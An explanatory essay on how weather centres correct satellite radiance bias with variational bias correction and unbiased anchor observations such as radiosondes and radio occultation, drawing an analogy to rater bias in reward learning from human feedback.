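# Unbiased anchor observations in satellite bias correction, and whether human feedback has any

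## How satellite bias is corrected, and what anchor observations do

In weather forecasting, an anchor observation is a measurement that a forecasting centre trusts enough to use without correcting it for bias. Bias is error that persists on average, while random error averages out. Most satellite data are too biased to use raw, so forecasting centres estimate the bias and subtract it. They do this in the same calculation that estimates the state of the atmosphere, which means estimating both the bias and the atmospheric state from the same satellite data. Anchors, mainly weather balloons and a technique that uses navigation satellites, make it possible to separate the two.

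AI developers face a similar problem. In reward learning, they infer from human feedback what they should train an AI system to achieve. Human judgements also contain systematic errors, and researchers disagree about whether any feedback is trustworthy enough to reveal them.

### Combining a forecast with observations

A weather forecast has to start from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere everywhere, including over oceans and deserts, where there are few ground instruments. Data assimilation produces this estimate, called the analysis, by combining new measurements with a recent short forecast, called the background, which serves as the first guess. The next forecast then starts from the analysis. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, repeats this cycle every six hours for its global model and every hour for its UK model.

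*From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues) reports that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives around 800 million observations a day. After quality control, about 60 million are available to its forecasting system, most from some 90 satellite instruments. Machine-learning forecasts still need an analysis. ECMWF's deep-learning system went into operation in February 2025, and Dance (2025) notes that it needs the same kind of starting state as the physics-based one.

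How much should a new measurement move the first guess? That depends on how uncertain each of them is. Suppose the background temperature at some point is 10 degrees, a thermometer there reads 12, and both have the same error variance. The best estimate x minimises (10 − x)² + (12 − x)², which gives 11. A real system does this for a very long list of numbers at once, by minimising a cost function:

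```
J(x) = (x_b − x)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x_b − x)  +  (y − h(x))ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − h(x))
```

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, x_b the background and y the observations. The matrices B and R hold the error variances and covariances of the background and the observations, so an uncertain source gets little weight. The observation operator h converts a model state into what an instrument would measure in that state. Satellites measure radiance, the intensity of the radiation that reaches them, rather than air temperature, so for satellite observations h includes a radiative transfer model, which calculates how radiation passes through the atmosphere.

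The recipe assumes that errors on both sides average to zero. Dee's *Bias and data assimilation* (2006) calls such methods "bias-blind" and shows that, to a first approximation, the average error of the analysis is a weighted average of its inputs' average errors. Any weight given to a biased input therefore carries some of its bias into the analysis. If a forecast that runs 2 degrees cold is combined with an accurate thermometer at equal weights, the analysis will run 1 degree cold. Giving the thermometer more weight reduces the bias but adds more of the thermometer's noise.

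### Why satellite radiances need correction

When satellite readings differ from the forecast on average, there is usually more than one cause. McNally and colleagues (2006), in *A variational approach to satellite bias correction*, list the possibilities: the instrument may have a fault, such as poor calibration; the radiative transfer model may contain approximations that are inaccurate in some atmospheric conditions; or the forecast itself may be wrong.

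These errors usually vary with the time of day, the air mass below and the instrument's viewing angle. Some also drift over time. Laloyaux's ECMWF lecture, *Observation and Model Bias Correction*, shows a channel (a narrow band of wavelengths the instrument measures) on the Meteosat-9 satellite whose bias grew as ice built up on the sensor. Systematic errors in radiances can also exceed the signal the centre wants to measure, according to *Radio occultation observations as anchor observations in numerical weather prediction models* (2014).

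Centres want to remove the errors of the instrument and of the radiative transfer model, but not those of the forecast, because correcting a satellite for a forecast error would shift good data towards a bad forecast. As Laloyaux tells students, "there is no true reference in the real world", so centres can compute only the difference between the satellite reading and its forecast equivalent, which combines all these errors.

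For a long time, ECMWF used a bias correction scheme that, as McNally and colleagues describe, aimed to remove every systematic difference between radiances and forecast. In effect, it corrected the data to the model. This worked well enough while the satellites were poorly calibrated and the forecast was comparatively unbiased. In the late 1990s, a new and very stable microwave instrument, AMSU-A, came into service, and ECMWF extended its model into the high stratosphere, where the model had large errors that varied over time. The old scheme was then correcting AMSU-A data towards a model that was less accurate than the instrument.

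### Estimating the state and the bias together

Variational bias correction, or VarBC, was the replacement. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction had been running a version since the mid-1990s, and ECMWF adopted it for all satellite radiances in 2006. The idea is to treat the instruments' biases as further unknowns and solve for them alongside the state of the atmosphere. Dee writes the cost function as a sum of three terms:

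```
J(x, β) =  (x_b − x)ᵀ B_x⁻¹ (x_b − x)
         + (β_b − β)ᵀ B_β⁻¹ (β_b − β)
         + (y − h(x) − b(x, β))ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − h(x) − b(x, β))
```

The first term is the old background term. It charges a cost for moving the estimated atmosphere away from the forecast.

The second term does the same for β, the list of bias coefficients. The first guess, β_b, is normally the previous cycle's value, so this term penalizes changes in the coefficients from one cycle to the next.

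The third term measures how badly the observations fit after correction. The calculation takes each reading y and subtracts both h(x), the value that the estimated atmosphere x would produce, and b(x, β), the estimated bias. The remainder is the misfit. Changing x or β can therefore close a persistent gap between satellite and forecast, and the minimisation finds the combination of changes that makes the sum of all the terms smallest.

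The bias itself has a deliberately simple form, a weighted sum of a few predictors:

```
b(x, β) = β₀ p₀ + β₁ p₁(x) + β₂ p₂(x) + …
```

The predictor p₀ always equals 1, so β₀ is a constant offset. The other predictors are properties of the air or surface under the satellite. *Variational bias correction of radiance data in the ECMWF system* (Dee, 2004) lists the ones then available: the thickness of several atmospheric layers (the vertical distance between two pressure levels, which grows as the air warms), surface temperature, the total water in the column, and surface wind speed. ECMWF used the constant and four of these for AMSU-A, but only the constant for AIRS, an infrared instrument. Each channel of each sensor gets its own coefficients. JCSDA's *Variational Bias Correction in UFO*, the documentation of software from the US Joint Center for Satellite Data Assimilation, still gives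 the same formula, with a longer list of predictors.

Each channel has only a few predictors, partly to avoid overfitting. Laloyaux also stresses that a flexible bias formula can absorb errors that belong to the forecast. For example, if the forecast is too cold wherever the air is humid, and column water is one of the predictors, β can fit the forecast's error and wrongly attribute it to the satellite.

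The matrix B_β controls how closely the coefficients stay to their previous values. In the 2004 paper, Dee sets the variance of each coefficient to σ²/N, where σ² is the error variance of a single observation in that channel, so the old value has the same weight as N current observations. Dee's example is N = 10,000. For a constant offset, with the atmosphere held fixed, a cycle with m new observations then closes a fraction m/(m + N) of the gap between the old value and the value implied by the new data. A clear channel with 5,000 readings per cycle closes a third of the remaining gap each cycle, and almost none is left after a week of twelve-hour cycles. A channel obscured by cloud, with 300 readings per cycle, closes 3% each cycle, and two-thirds of the gap remains after the same week. Dee considers this slow adjustment appropriate because a few local patches of data should not determine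 a coefficient that applies worldwide. The Met Office controls the speed of adjustment with a "bias-halving time".

Reprocessed data from 1986 show how the correction adapts. On 1 November, the readings from one channel of a microwave instrument on the NOAA-9 satellite shifted abruptly, possibly because of solar flares. Quality control at first rejected most of the channel's readings. The few it accepted began to change the coefficients, and within days the system was accepting the channel's data again. McNally and colleagues point out that the fit to balloon temperatures barely changed in the meantime, which is decent evidence that the system correctly attributed the shift to the instrument.

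### A difference of two degrees

An example with one temperature to estimate shows why the balloons matter. Suppose the forecast temperature for a layer of air is 10 degrees, and the satellite reading, converted to a temperature, is 12. Let x be the true temperature and β the satellite's bias, and ignore the satellite's random error, so x + β = 12.

The satellite reading is fitted perfectly by x = 10 with β = 2, by x = 12 with β = 0, and by every combination in between that has the same sum. If the forecast has an error variance of 1, and the first guess for the bias is zero, also with variance 1, the cost function is lowest at 11 degrees with a bias of 1. The satellite reading doesn't favour that answer over the others. It depends on the two variances, which somebody chose beforehand. If the variance of the bias is raised to 3, the answer becomes 10.5 degrees with a bias of 1.5.

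Suppose a radiosonde, a balloon-borne instrument that measures the air directly, adds a reading with an error variance of 0.1. If it reads 10, the minimum moves to x = 10.17 and β = 1.83, which attributes nearly all of the discrepancy to satellite bias. If it reads 12, the minimum moves to x = 11.83 and β = 0.17, which attributes nearly all of it to forecast error.

*The importance of the timing of anchor observations* (Fowler, Francis and colleagues, 2025) solves the same one-variable case in general. The error variances of the anchor and the forecast enter the formula in exactly the same way, so swapping them does not change the weight of the satellite data in the bias estimate. Nothing in the formula marks either reference as the truth, and they differ only in precision. The calculation would therefore also produce the second result above, which clears the satellite of bias, if the air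 really were at 10 degrees and the balloon's thermometer read 2 degrees warm. The balloon is an anchor because people at the forecasting centre decided to give it no bias coefficient of its own.

Differences of this size occur in practice. Laloyaux shows an infrared channel on the NOAA-14 satellite that read 2.0 degrees above the forecast on average, while the same channel on NOAA-16 showed no significant difference. If the two records cover similar conditions, the comparison already suggests that the NOAA-14 instrument is at fault, since a forecast error should have appeared in both. But such a comparison cannot reveal errors that the instruments share, and two sensors of the same design, interpreted with the same radiative transfer model, may share quite a lot of error.

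McNally and colleagues describe a harder case at ECMWF in 2005. Radiosondes over the Northern Hemisphere indicated that the forecast was too cold in the lower stratosphere. The AMSU-A radiances for those heights seemed to agree with the forecast, but only because an earlier bias correction had shifted them towards it. Without that correction, they too would have indicated that the forecast was too cold. Staff had tried removing corrections from some channels by hand, but could not strike a balance between channels that measure overlapping layers of air. VarBC estimated the bias coefficients in the same calculation that used the radiosondes. Over several weeks the coefficients shrank, the radiances warmed the analysis, and the cold bias disappeared.

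### What the method requires

According to Dee, any such scheme needs a model of the bias, meaning a formula with a few adjustable parameters, and a reference against which to fit those parameters. The predictors provide the model. The reference is harder to find because it should be unbiased, and none is known for certain to be. Practitioners use independent observations, the background, or an earlier analysis as substitutes.

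In the scheme before VarBC, staff estimated the biases from data near radiosonde sites, where the forecast was likely to be most accurate, and then applied the results everywhere. In VarBC, all data in the analysis influence the bias coefficients, and the analysis itself is the reference. Dee considers this consistent, in that every piece of information affects the estimate of every unknown, but warns that it does not guarantee a correct attribution.

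Attributing a bias to the wrong source does more harm than leaving it uncorrected. If the forecast is biased but the scheme attributes the bias to the satellite, it adjusts the satellite data to match the forecast. The analysis then keeps the forecast's error, and the one source that could have revealed the error appears to confirm it. A bias-blind analysis would fall somewhere between the two sources, and their disagreement would still be visible. Dee therefore advises that when a bias certainly exists but its source is uncertain, leaving it uncorrected may be the safest course.

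Any scheme that corrects bias will shrink the average adjustment between forecast and analysis, because it is designed to, and Dee notes that it may do so for the wrong reason. A smaller adjustment is therefore not enough to show that the analysis has improved, which has to be tested separately. ECMWF usually judged this by the fit to observations that had not been corrected towards the model, above all radiosondes.

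Physical reasoning can sometimes show whether the instrument or the forecast model is wrong at heights that balloons don't reach. AMSU-A's channel 14 senses the upper stratosphere. Dee recounts that its average difference from the forecast rose and fell with the seasons by about 3 degrees, in opposite phase in the two hemispheres. A fault in an instrument that circles the whole globe would be unlikely to follow the local season, so the pattern pointed to the forecast model, and comparison with independent research data confirmed this. ECMWF began to use the channel with no correction, which McNally and colleagues call a courageous decision.

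### The main anchors and what they cover

Definitions of an anchor differ slightly. *The effective use of anchor observations in variational bias correction* (Francis, Fowler and colleagues, 2023) defines anchors as the observations that a centre does not bias-correct within the assimilation. Two years later, Fowler and colleagues define them as assimilated observations with negligible bias. The first definition concerns how a centre treats a measurement, and the second concerns the measurement's actual bias. Good practice makes the two coincide, but the cost function does not guarantee it. From here on, "anchor" means a measurement that a centre treats as having negligible bias and therefore leaves uncorrected.

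Two kinds of measurement carry most of the load.

Radiosondes record temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in fine vertical detail as they rise to about 26 kilometres, where the pressure is roughly 20 hectopascals. Weather services have used them in computer forecasts for more than seventy years. Their horizontal coverage is weaker, because most are launched from populated land, with a few from ships. The United States has nearly 100 launch sites, which normally release one balloon each every twelve hours, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service ordered to resume twice-daily weather balloon launches*. Radiosondes also have biases, for example from sunlight on the sensor, and centres try to remove these before assimilation.

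In radio occultation, a satellite in low orbit receives signals from a navigation satellite, such as one of the GPS fleet, as that satellite rises or sets behind the Earth's edge. The atmosphere bends and delays the signal by an amount that depends on the temperature and humidity of the air along the path. As the path sweeps through successive heights, the receiver collects a vertical profile. Bowler and Lewis (2026), in *Experiments with a large number of GNSS-RO observations through the ROMEX collaboration*, put the current supply at approximately 19,400 profiles a day. The profiles cover the whole globe, including the oceans. They give temperature from the stratosphere down to the middle and lower troposphere, and humidity near the bottom, but they don't measure wind directly. Significant numbers of profiles became available only in 2006, so reconstructions of earlier weather have to rely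 on balloons.

In the 2014 study of radio occultation as an anchor, using three months of these data in the US operational system made the bias corrections for infrared and microwave radiances from other instruments smaller and more accurate. More of those radiances also passed quality control.

A few satellite channels also serve as anchors. AMSU-A channel 14 peaks at around 2 hectopascals, above the useful range of both balloons and occultation. ECMWF (2020) assumes that this channel has some bias, but less than the forecast model, and so also uses it to stabilize the corrections of other stratospheric channels. The Met Office similarly leaves some infrared channels uncorrected to anchor its estimate of surface temperature. An observation can therefore serve as an anchor even if it is biased, provided the alternative is worse.

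### Learning a reward from human judgements

Developers use reward learning because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer or a well-behaved household robot. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual setup, in which developers assume that a true reward function scores behaviour. They have no access to this function, so they learn an estimate of it from human feedback and train the AI system to score highly on the estimate. People can give feedback in many forms, including demonstrations, corrections and ratings, but by far the most common for language models is the pairwise comparison, in which a person sees two outputs and picks the better one.

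To turn choices into scores, developers generally use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every output a score r and makes the probability of a choice depend on the scores:

```
P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))
                    = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))
```

The probability that A wins depends only on the difference in scores. Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The reward model is a learned function, usually a neural network, that takes an output and returns its score. Developers adjust its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

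The Bradley–Terry model allows for random error, and raters' occasional mistakes average out over enough comparisons. Rater bias, a systematic difference between raters' judgements and the target those judgements are meant to measure, does not average out. Suppose raters give extra credit to answers in a confident tone, whether or not the confidence is deserved, and let b(A) be the extra credit that answer A receives. Their choices then follow r + b, and so do the fitted scores. A developer can recover only this sum from comparisons alone, just as the satellite reading in the example above gave only x + β. Unlike in the weather case, a bias that is the same for every output cancels, because only differences between outputs matter, so the harmful biases are those that vary from one output to another.

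| Satellite assimilation | Reward learning |
|---|---|
| True state of the atmosphere | Target reward |
| Satellite radiances | Rater judgements |
| Instrument and radiative transfer bias | Rater bias |
| Forecast model, which supplies the background | The reward model's prior assumptions |
| Anchor observation | Unknown |

The forecast model corresponds only loosely to its counterpart in the table. Its forecast, called the background, is a definite prediction based on physics and earlier observations, and forecasting centres can estimate its error from past forecasts. Before fitting, a reward model has only tendencies that come from its architecture and any training before the human feedback, and nobody has a comparable record of their error.

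Rater judgements are also less orderly than radiances. Metz and colleagues treat each piece of feedback as depending on the rater's state (what they know, how tired they are), the interface and the AI system being judged. An instrument's bias also depends on circumstances, but for many channels four or five predictors describe it fairly well.

The correspondence in the first row is the loosest. The atmosphere has a physical state, though nobody knows it exactly. A layer of air has some temperature whether or not anyone measures it, and someone can always send up a second thermometer to check the first. If the two differ by 2 degrees in the same air, at least one is wrong. Whether human feedback has a comparable target is open to dispute. Metz and colleagues concede in a footnote that a true reward function might not exist in many settings, particularly where the only standard is subjective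 and perhaps inconsistent preference, as with aesthetic criteria. Their household robot, for example, has to learn where its particular owners like things put away, and the family next door may want the opposite. Similarly, two raters who disagree about a poem may both be reporting their preferences accurately, and no one can call either of them biased without first deciding whose preferences the target reward should represent.

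## What happens to the correction when anchors are weak, misplaced or missing

In the two-degree example, one accurate balloon in the right layer of air was enough to attribute most of the discrepancy to its true source. Most of the globe has no balloon nearby. Anchors may also carry too little weight against the forecast, or measure a different region, height or variable from the satellite channel that needs correcting. The minimisation still produces a bias estimate then, but an uncertain amount of the forecast model's own error ends up in it.

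### One variable, followed through many cycles

John Eyre of the Met Office worked out how weak, misplaced or missing anchors affect the correction in the simplest possible system, which has a single number to estimate, such as the temperature of one layer of air. *Observation bias correction schemes in data assimilation systems* (Eyre, 2016) gives the theory, and *The effect of NWP model bias on radiance bias correction schemes* (Eyre, 2017) goes through the algebra.

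The analysis x_a is a weighted average of the background x_b, the anchors y₁ and the satellite observations y₂ after correction. Random errors average out, so the biases b combine with the same weights:

```
x_a = w_b x_b + w₁ y₁ + w₂ y₂        with  w_b + w₁ + w₂ = 1
b_a = w_b b_b + w₁ b₁ + w₂ b₂
```

VarBC shifts the satellite data until they agree, on average, with the analysis. Once it has settled, the corrected data have the same bias as the analysis, so b₂ equals b_a. If the anchors are unbiased, b₁ is zero, and the second equation becomes:

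```
b_a = b_b (1 − w₁ − w₂) / (1 − w₂)
```

Then comes the forecast. A model with a systematic error drifts away from the true state towards a climate of its own, whose bias is b_m. If it covers a fraction α of the remaining distance in each cycle, the next background has this bias:

```
next b_b = (1 − α) b_a + α b_m
```

After many cycles the background bias stops changing. Setting the next b_b equal to the current one, and writing g for α/(1 − α), gives the result:

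```
b_b = b_m × g(1 − w₂) / (g(1 − w₂) + w₁)
b_a = b_m × g(1 − w₁ − w₂) / (g(1 − w₂) + w₁)
```

Eyre chose w₁ = w₂ = 0.2 and g = 0.1 to resemble the Met Office's global system. This value of g corresponds to a drift that takes about three days. With these values, the background retains 0.08/0.28, or about 0.29, of the model's bias, and the analysis retains about 0.21. If the model's climate is 2 degrees too cold, the analysis will be 0.43 degrees too cold even with perfect anchors. The corrected satellite data will be too cold by the same amount, because VarBC has matched them to the analysis.

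In the following table, g stays at 0.1 and the total weight of the observations stays at 0.4, while weight moves from the anchors to the corrected observations.

| Anchor weight w₁ | Corrected weight w₂ | Share of model bias in background | Share of model bias in analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
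| 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

Without anchors, the background and the analysis both keep the whole of the model's bias, however much weight the satellite data have. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula for b_b by 1 − w₂ shows why:

```
b_b = b_m × g / (g + r)        with  r = w₁ / (w_b + w₁)
```

Once the system has settled, its analysis has the same bias as one made from the forecast and the anchors alone. The corrected observations already match the analysis, so they cannot pull it in any direction, and their weight does not affect its bias. Only the anchors' weight relative to the forecast matters. In *Bias correction of observations based on an analysis*, Buehner (2020) presented a scheme for Canada's weather service that estimates the corrections from such an analysis, with anchors as the only observations.

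Eyre warns that model bias will matter more as centres correct a larger share of their observations. In his model this is true when the corrected observations take weight from the anchors, as they do in the table. If they took weight only from the forecast, r would rise and the bias would fall.

With g = 0.1, an unanchored system drifts about 9% of the remaining distance to the model's own climate in each cycle. At four cycles a day, it closes about two-thirds of the initial gap in three days, provided that the bias correction keeps up.

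If the system has no anchors and the model has no drift, the formula gives 0/0, so the original equations are needed. They reduce to b_a = b_b and next b_b = b_a, so any initial error persists indefinitely. Even a perfect forecast model does not remove the error, because the model carries it forward and VarBC adjusts the satellite data to agree with the forecast.

Anchors with a bias of their own draw the result towards that bias. Keeping b₁ in the equations gives:

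```
b_b = (g(1 − w₂) b_m + w₁ b₁) / (g(1 − w₂) + w₁)
```

With Eyre's values, the background's bias is 0.29 b_m + 0.71 b₁, where b_m is the model's bias and b₁ is the anchors' bias. Anchors that read 0.5 degrees too warm make the background 0.36 degrees too warm, even if the model's own climate is correct. The two biases can also cancel, as when a model 2 degrees too cold and anchors 0.8 degrees too warm produce an unbiased background. An unbiased background therefore isn't proof that either the model or the anchors are unbiased.

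Eyre also compared VarBC with the Met Office's older scheme, which corrected the satellite data towards the background. With the same weights, the old scheme would leave 0.33 of the model bias in the background if staff kept reapplying it, compared with 0.29 for VarBC. When the Met Office switched to VarBC in March 2016, the error of its one-day forecasts of mid-level pressure patterns fell by 7.1% in the Northern Hemisphere and 5.9% in the Southern. Because VarBC reduces the remaining model bias only slightly, most of that improvement probably came from something else, such as corrections that kept up with changes in the instruments.

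### Anchors in the wrong place

A single number cannot represent an atmosphere in which some regions have many anchors and others have none. Eyre expected the contamination to vary a good deal with region, height and variable. Francis and colleagues extended the theory to many variables and asked where the anchors have to be. For a first cycle in which the bias coefficients start out correct on average, they derive:

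```
average error in β = −K H (I − D) × average error in x_b
```

H converts an error in the state into an error in what the satellite would measure. K is the sensitivity of the bias coefficients to the satellite data. D depends on the anchors' precision and on how the forecast's errors at different places are correlated. The anchors keep almost all of the forecast's bias out of the coefficients when D is close to the identity matrix I, and none of it when D is zero.

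When anchors and satellite measure exactly the same quantities at the same places and times, a precise enough anchor protects the correction almost completely from the background's bias. For one variable, D is then B/(B + R), where B is the error variance of the background and R that of the anchor. Fowler and colleagues use variances of 1 for the background and the satellite reading, and 0.5 for the bias coefficient. With those values and no anchor, a single cycle passes 20% of the background's bias into the coefficient. An anchor with variance 1 reduces this to 12.5%, and one with variance 0.01 reduces it to 0.3%.

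At the other extreme, the forecast's errors at the anchor locations are uncorrelated with its errors where the satellite observes, so knowing the errors in one place doesn't help estimate those in the other. The anchors then drop out of the equation for β and reduce neither the average error nor the random error in β, no matter how precise they are.

Overlap in this sense depends on correlated errors and does not require two instruments to measure the same spot. A radiosonde can help to correct a channel that senses air some distance away if the forecast tends to be wrong in the same way at both places. (For reward learning, the corresponding question is whether raters' errors on tasks that people can check go together with their errors on tasks that people cannot.)

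The assimilation system does not observe these correlations directly. People estimate them and enter them in the matrix B_x. Francis and colleagues tested what follows with the Lorenz 96 model, a standard toy atmosphere of 40 values arranged in a circle. Each value changes according to:

```
dx_k/dt = −x_{k−2} x_{k−1} + x_{k−1} x_{k+1} − x_k + F
```

The first two terms move the quantity around the circle, the third damps it, and the forcing F adds to it. Francis and colleagues placed anchors at the odd-numbered points and biased satellite observations at the even-numbered ones. They gave the forecast a bias of 0.3 in different places, varied the distance over which its assumed errors were correlated, and ran each case 1,000 times, with one cycle per run.

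Longer correlations helped when the forecast had the same bias at all 40 points, because the bias measured by the anchors at the odd points was also present at the even ones. When the forecast was biased only at the satellite's points, the contamination stayed significant at every correlation length, because the anchors were at points where the forecast had no bias.

The result was worse when the forecast was biased only at the points the anchors observed. Longer correlations then increased the error in the coefficients, so the anchors introduced a bias. Francis and colleagues suggest how this could happen with real radiosondes. If the forecast is too cold over land but correct over the sea, radiosondes warm the analysis over land, and the assumed correlation also warms it over the neighbouring sea. A satellite that reads correctly over the sea then looks too cold, and VarBC applies an unnecessary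 correction.

Radiosondes and radio occultation together cover temperature well, but they cover wind and humidity less well. Francis and colleagues single out humidity in the upper troposphere, where forecast models have known biases and few radiosondes give usable readings.

In their last experiment, the damage appeared slowly. The toy forecast had a forcing of 8.8 where the truth had 8, a much milder error than in the later study by Fowler and colleagues, and both kinds of observation covered every point. The bias in the state levelled off after about 20 cycles, but the bias in the coefficient took about 90. They estimate that one cycle represents seven and a half hours, which would make this about six days for the state and four weeks for the coefficient. A short trial of a new observing network could therefore end before the full effect on the corrections had appeared.

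### Anchors at the wrong time

The Met Office and ECMWF use four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var), which fits a forecast to observations made at different times within a window of several hours. 4D-Var estimates the state of the atmosphere at the start of this assimilation window, and the forecast model carries that state forward to the time of each observation. A biased model accumulates error as it runs, so its forecast is further from the truth late in the window than early in it.

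Fowler and colleagues illustrate the consequences with one variable and a window of ten steps. At each step the model multiplies any existing error by 1.025 and adds a bias of 0.01. The background starts the window with a bias of 0.112, which is what the model would have accumulated over the previous one. Putting these numbers into their formula gives the following average errors in the bias coefficient after one cycle:

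| Timing within the window | Anchor variance 1 | Anchor variance near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor and satellite both at the end | −0.023 | 0 |
| Satellite halfway, anchor at the end | −0.010 | +0.015 |
| Anchor halfway, satellite at the end | −0.032 | −0.018 |

A negative error means that some of the model's warm bias has gone into the satellite correction, which makes the satellite look colder than it is.

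An early anchor gives no information about the bias that the model develops after the anchor's reading. Making the anchor more precise increases the part of the error caused by this later bias. The system becomes more certain of its forecast for the later time, so it attributes more of any remaining discrepancy to the satellite. In the example, this part of the error grows from 0.012 to 0.018 as the anchor becomes perfect, although the total error still falls.

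A late anchor has the opposite problem because it reflects some bias that had not yet built up when the satellite took its reading. This adds an error of the opposite sign, which offsets the remaining error when the anchor is moderately precise and outweighs it when the anchor is very precise.

Precise anchors at the end of the window can also harm the estimate of the atmosphere. 4D-Var looks for a starting state from which the forecast passes through the observations. If the model drifts warm and a perfect anchor fixes the end of the forecast, 4D-Var can fit the anchor only by starting too cold. With the numbers above, the starting state is 0.088 too low and the final state is exactly right. The next background comes from the end of the window, so this error does not pass directly into the next cycle.

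For these reasons Fowler and colleagues recommend having anchors late in the window and satellite data earlier. A centre reprocessing old data cannot change when balloons were launched, but it can set its windows so that more of the scarce anchors fall near the end.

### A correction that points away from the truth

The formulas describe one cycle. To see how errors in the coefficients affect the next cycle, Fowler and colleagues ran the 40-variable Lorenz 96 model with a forcing of 8 for the truth and 12 for the forecast. They deliberately made the model error very large, and it added an average of 0.337 to each variable over a window.

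Every satellite observation had a bias of 0.5, so a perfect coefficient would also be 0.5. The anchors had no bias. Both kinds of observation covered all 40 points, the most favourable spatial arrangement. The satellite observations had an error variance of 1, and the team tested anchors with an error variance of 4 and then 0.25. They ran ten cycles and averaged the results over 500 repetitions with different random errors.

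With the imprecise anchors, the error in the coefficient grew from cycle to cycle at every timing. It grew most when the anchors came halfway through the window and the satellite data at the end. By the third cycle, the average error in this arrangement had passed −0.5. Because the true bias was +0.5, the estimated bias was below zero on average, so the correction raised satellite readings that were already too high and left them less accurate than the uncorrected data.

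The coefficient's error also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation above 0.5 at every timing. With the imprecise anchors, a single run could therefore easily have moved the data the wrong way, even where the average run did not.

The one-cycle theory predicted that placing the anchors halfway would give the best estimate of the state. With imprecise anchors, this placement gave the worst estimate, because bad corrections accumulated and contaminated the state. With precise anchors, the errors grew much less, and the halfway placement gave the smallest bias in the state but still the largest in the coefficient.

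The experiment shows that unbiased anchors at every point are not enough to keep a correction from pointing the wrong way, since the anchors' precision and timing also mattered. It doesn't show that operational corrections point the wrong way, because a real forecast model is far less biased than one with its forcing set 50% too high.

### Why a standard measure undervalues anchors

Weather services decide which instruments to pay for partly by estimating how much each kind of observation improves the forecast. The most direct way is a data-denial experiment, in which a centre reruns its system without some of the data and compares the forecasts, but this takes a lot of computing. Another method, forecast sensitivity to observation impact (FSOI), needs less. It takes the improvement that all observations together produced in one cycle and divides it among them by tracing the forecast error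 backwards through a simplified version of the model.

Fowler and colleagues computed both measures over 10,000 cycles of the Lorenz 96 model. Halving the anchors always damaged the forecast more than halving the satellite observations, which had little effect in some arrangements. Yet FSOI sometimes showed a larger impact for the satellite observations than for the anchors. The two measures disagreed most where model bias had contaminated the corrections most, which is also where the anchors were most needed.

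FSOI covers a single cycle. An anchor assimilated today improves today's analysis a little and also improves the bias coefficients, which make the satellite data more useful for weeks. In FSOI, that later benefit counts toward the satellite data. Fowler and colleagues therefore argue that radiances score highly in operational rankings partly because of the anchors.

Data-denial experiments have a related weakness. Centres don't know the true state of the atmosphere, so they often judge a forecast against a later analysis, which can understate the forecast's error if both contain the model's bias. In the toy model, losing half the anchors looked less harmful when the team judged forecasts against the system's own analysis than against the truth, especially when the anchors were precise.

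### Before and after radio occultation

The number of radio occultation profiles rose sharply during 2006, creating something close to a natural experiment. ECMWF's reanalyses reconstruct past weather by running a modern assimilation system over old observations. Bormann, Hersbach and Dee (2023), in *Observational bias correction in data assimilation*, show that these reanalyses have had a good anchor for stratospheric temperature since mid-2006. Before then, the model's biases affected the satellite corrections.

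ERA5, one of these reanalyses, has a pronounced cold bias in the lower stratosphere from 2000 to 2006. According to ECMWF's *Global stratospheric temperature bias in ERA5, and aspects of ERA5.1*, the model itself was too cold there, and there were too few occultation profiles to correct it. The memorandum attributes the bias to the background error covariances, the assumptions about how large the forecast's errors are and how they are related. The covariances ECMWF used for these years were inappropriate for a period before occultation data became plentiful.

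The remedy supports that diagnosis. ECMWF reran the period from 2000 with the covariances it had used for 1979 to 1999, and also restricted its use of some ozone data. The dataset's description, *ERA5.1*, reports that the rerun improved global average temperatures in the stratosphere and uppermost troposphere. This fits Eyre's formula, in which the effect of an anchor depends on its weight relative to the forecast, because the rerun could change that weight even though the anchors available in 2003 were the same.

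ECMWF's *GNSS radio occultation constellation observing system experiments* ran the forecasting system with 0, 5, 33, 67 and 100% of the radio occultation profiles from the summer of 2008, which had the largest number recorded up to then. The anchoring effect was still growing at 100%, and in the stratosphere it was stronger than that of radiosondes and aircraft.

Occultation profiles anchor the bias correction, and they also improve the analysis directly as measurements of the air they pass through. Lewis, Bowler and Forsythe (2024), in *The rise and rise of GNSS-RO*, separated the two roles at the Met Office. Removing occultation data changed average forecast error by 1.3% in the autumn of 2019 and by 2.07% in the winter of 2022/23, when far more profiles were available. For the second period, the team also ran the system without occultation data but with bias coefficients from the normal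 system, which used them, so any improvement over simply removing the data had to come from anchoring alone.

It was about 0.05%, a fortieth of the total. The bias coefficients shifted markedly for some channels, more than when the team withheld radiosondes. Most radiances fitted the forecast as well as before or better, but some infrared channels near the boundary between troposphere and stratosphere fitted noticeably worse. Lewis and colleagues conclude that occultation matters for VarBC but is mainly valuable when used directly.

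This is the most direct measurement available of what one anchor contributes, and the effect is small. But radiosondes and the uncorrected satellite channels were still in the system, so the trial measured the value of adding one anchor to others. Eyre's formula predicts the steepest losses when the last anchors disappear, and no operational centre has a reason to test that. The average also covers many forecast variables, including some at low levels where occultation has less influence.

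### When more anchors made forecasts worse

When the Met Office tested adding a large international collection of occultation data from 2022, its forecasts at first got worse, although extra profiles should help if anchoring does not saturate. Bowler and Lewis found that average error rose by 0.64% measured against radiosondes and by 1.33% measured against ECMWF's analyses. Removing all occultation data raised error more, by 2.04% and 4.52% respectively.

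The problem was a difference of about 0.05% between the measured bending of the signals and the bending the forecast implied at heights between 7 and 30 kilometres, where occultation is most accurate and carries the most weight. To compare a profile with the forecast, the system has to work out the height of each measurement, which depends on the air below. A persistent mismatch in the stratosphere could therefore lower the estimated pressure in the troposphere. With more profiles, this effect became strong enough to bias the forecast of pressure patterns far below the measurements.

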